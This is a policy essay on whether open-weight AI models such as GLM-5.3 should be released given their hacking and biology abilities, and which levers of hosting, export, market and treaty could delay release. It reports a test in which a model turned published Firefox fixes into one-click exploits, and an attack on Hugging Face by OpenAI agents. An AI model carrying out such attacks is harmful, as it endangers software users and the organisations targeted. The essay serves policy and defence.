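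Finding flaws faster helps only if fixes reach users, and a fix can itself help an attacker. Firefox's developers publish some fixes in the browser's open code before users receive the update. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) describes a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 worked backwards from such fixes and produced working attacks on six Firefox releases for about $1,000 each. The attacks required only one click from the user. A flaw can therefore become more dangerous for a short time after its maintainer fixes it, and software makers can respond by delivering fixes sooner after publishing them.

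This calculation fits biology poorly because nobody can patch a pathogen. A vaccine protects only the people who receive it, usually against one pathogen or a few related ones, so biology has no equivalent to halving the number of known flaws every two months.

A delay can still help if it gives society time to finish a particular defence. The US policy on screening synthetic DNA takes full effect in October 2027, so a restriction that began in December 2026 would have to last ten months. That is longer than any lag in the table of open-weight models, but AISI warns against applying its cyber results to other abilities. The biological lag could be longer if developers remove dangerous material from the training data of open-weight models, or shorter if they don't. This lag already matters because closed models outperform PhD-level experts at troubleshooting laboratory work, according to AISI's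 *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

### Why some developers prefer openness

Meta and Nvidia are only partly outside the arrangement. Both signed the White House accord, although according to 李, their chief executives had publicly questioned new AI regulation. Meta wants each company to take responsibility for its own products. Nvidia has a commercial reason to oppose limits because it sells chips to both open and closed developers.

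Z.ai argues more directly against restricted access, saying that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools and that a few closed-model providers shouldn't control them. It promised to audit selected open-source projects and provide models for defensive work. It also planned to limit GLM-5.3's most sensitive cyber functions to verified users, much as OpenAI and Anthropic do. However, people who run their own copy of a model don't have to follow such rules.

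Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards. A researcher at Concordia AI, quoted in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying open weights. The delay was a real change in practice, but at the faster patching rate, defenders would fix only about 15% of known flaws in two weeks.

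Open-source groups can point to a successful defence. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked in July. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. In the same article, Papadatos calls this overstated, pointing out that a hospital cannot adapt as quickly as a ransomware gang, which can change its tactics in a week.

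Open weights have other benefits for defenders. A bank can examine confidential code without sending it to an AI company, and its tools won't stop working because a supplier changes or withdraws the model. Open-weight models can also be cheap. Mediafax reports a test by the evaluation company Vals in which DeepSeek completed 73% of the objectives in simulated break-ins for about $2–3 per attempt. GPT-6 Sol, with the looser limits of OpenAI's Daybreak programme, completed 81% for $17–46. But low prices also help criminals. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* notes that organisations running their own copies have to manage access and monitoring themselves.

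The argument for openness is strongest for capabilities that defenders have already used for months, particularly since some defenders never pass a vetting process. It is much weaker for a new capability, because attackers can exploit a flaw immediately while defenders still have to write, test and distribute a fix. Developers could keep most of the benefits of openness by giving open-source maintainers early access and publishing the weights once the worst flaws are fixed.

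### What Chinese signatories have published

As of June 2026, Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, was one of the three Chinese signatories that had not published the framework they promised in Seoul. Outsiders therefore had no published threshold by which to judge the company's release of the most capable open-weight hacking model of August 2026.

In July 2025 Chinese companies updated their domestic pledge of December 2024, and five more companies signed it. The update calls for companies to assess the misuse of AI in "frontier fields" more thoroughly, which Zhang and colleagues think may refer to catastrophic misuse. Most signatories have published little that would let outsiders check their work.

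The most detailed Chinese framework comes from the non-profit Shanghai AI Laboratory, which published it with Concordia AI in July 2025. It sets "yellow lines" that call for more protection and "red lines" that can stop further development or release, with thresholds for hacking, biological threats and loss of control. It is meant as an example for other developers and doesn't bind Z.ai or DeepSeek.

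In November 2025, the government-affiliated China Academy of Information and Communications Technology reported on its own tests of 15 code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family, and rated two as high risk. One of its concerns was how often people without professional skills could get complete attack code. This suggests that Chinese institutions also worry about uplift, even though the companies disclose little.

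### Conditions on hosting and computing

Platforms that distribute models could require developers to submit hacking and biology test results before publishing new weights, and could remove modified copies whose makers advertise that the safeguards are gone. Developers could still publish elsewhere, and a platform can't retrieve copies already downloaded. Such conditions would therefore work best before release and with developers that value a large platform's audience.

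Cloud companies can also intervene, because large models need expensive computers. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Flash has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At one byte per parameter, the weights would take up 320 gigabytes, more memory than an ordinary personal computer has. A criminal who rents computers to run the model could face identity checks or lose the account after suspicious activity. But providers shouldn't routinely inspect private conversations and code, so they would have to rely mainly on account records and reports of abuse.

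Smaller models will gradually make cloud checks less useful. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models able to run on consumer graphics cards matched frontier performance within a year. Cloud checks might therefore add months of protection after an open-weight release, but probably not years.

### Export controls

Governments can restrict exports of the chips that developers need to train large models. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Despite this advantage, American companies' models are only months ahead of the best Chinese open-weight models. The gap might have been shorter without chip controls, but nobody can test this.

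Controls on the models themselves are less promising. The June 2026 order against Anthropic applied to an American company that could switch off its own servers. A similar order can't remove an openly released Chinese model from computers around the world, and a ban on using it would stop law-abiding defenders more reliably than criminals. Export controls are better suited to slowing the training of future models and protecting closed weights from theft than to containing weights already public.

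### Access to markets

Countries that don't build frontier models could still set conditions for selling them there. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr for countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil and EU members to act together. Developers would have to pass tests before deployment and accept independent audits to sell in these countries' combined markets. The governments could also share testing facilities and incident reports.

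Companies that give away their models' weights can still lose sales. Z.ai, for example, sells access to its models and has attracted Western developers. Making testing a condition of selling in a foreign market could persuade such a company to test a model before publishing it, if sales there were worth more to it than the freedom to publish immediately. The condition would have little influence over a group that earns nothing abroad, and it would come too late if it applied only when a company began selling a model whose weights were already online.

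China could influence its own developers more directly. Since 2023 it has required many public AI services to register and pass a security assessment before launch. Zhang and colleagues note that the current rules mainly address content and ordinary security problems, and they recommend also requiring tests for catastrophic risks and a safety framework. According to The Next Web, the United States has a gap too, because its voluntary testing scheme doesn't cover open-source models.

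### Agreements between governments

An agreement that included the United States and China would cover the developers that matter most here. LaForge and Orr want governments to agree on international limits before an AI summit in Geneva in June 2027, and more than 30 political leaders have endorsed a call for an international AI agency. But neither the American nor the Chinese government signed the Paris call, and China may see limits on open weights as a way to protect the lead of American companies that keep their weights closed.

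An agreement that only restricts publishing weights would be easier to verify than a limit on secret research. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, any government can download them and check whether the model exceeds the agreed threshold. Governments would still have to agree on the tests. The agreement would also need a notice period before publication, because published weights can't be recalled.

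This period does not need to be long. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI completed its assessment 22 days later, on 8 July. If CAISI had been given 30 days' notice and access to the model, it could have finished before anyone else downloaded it.
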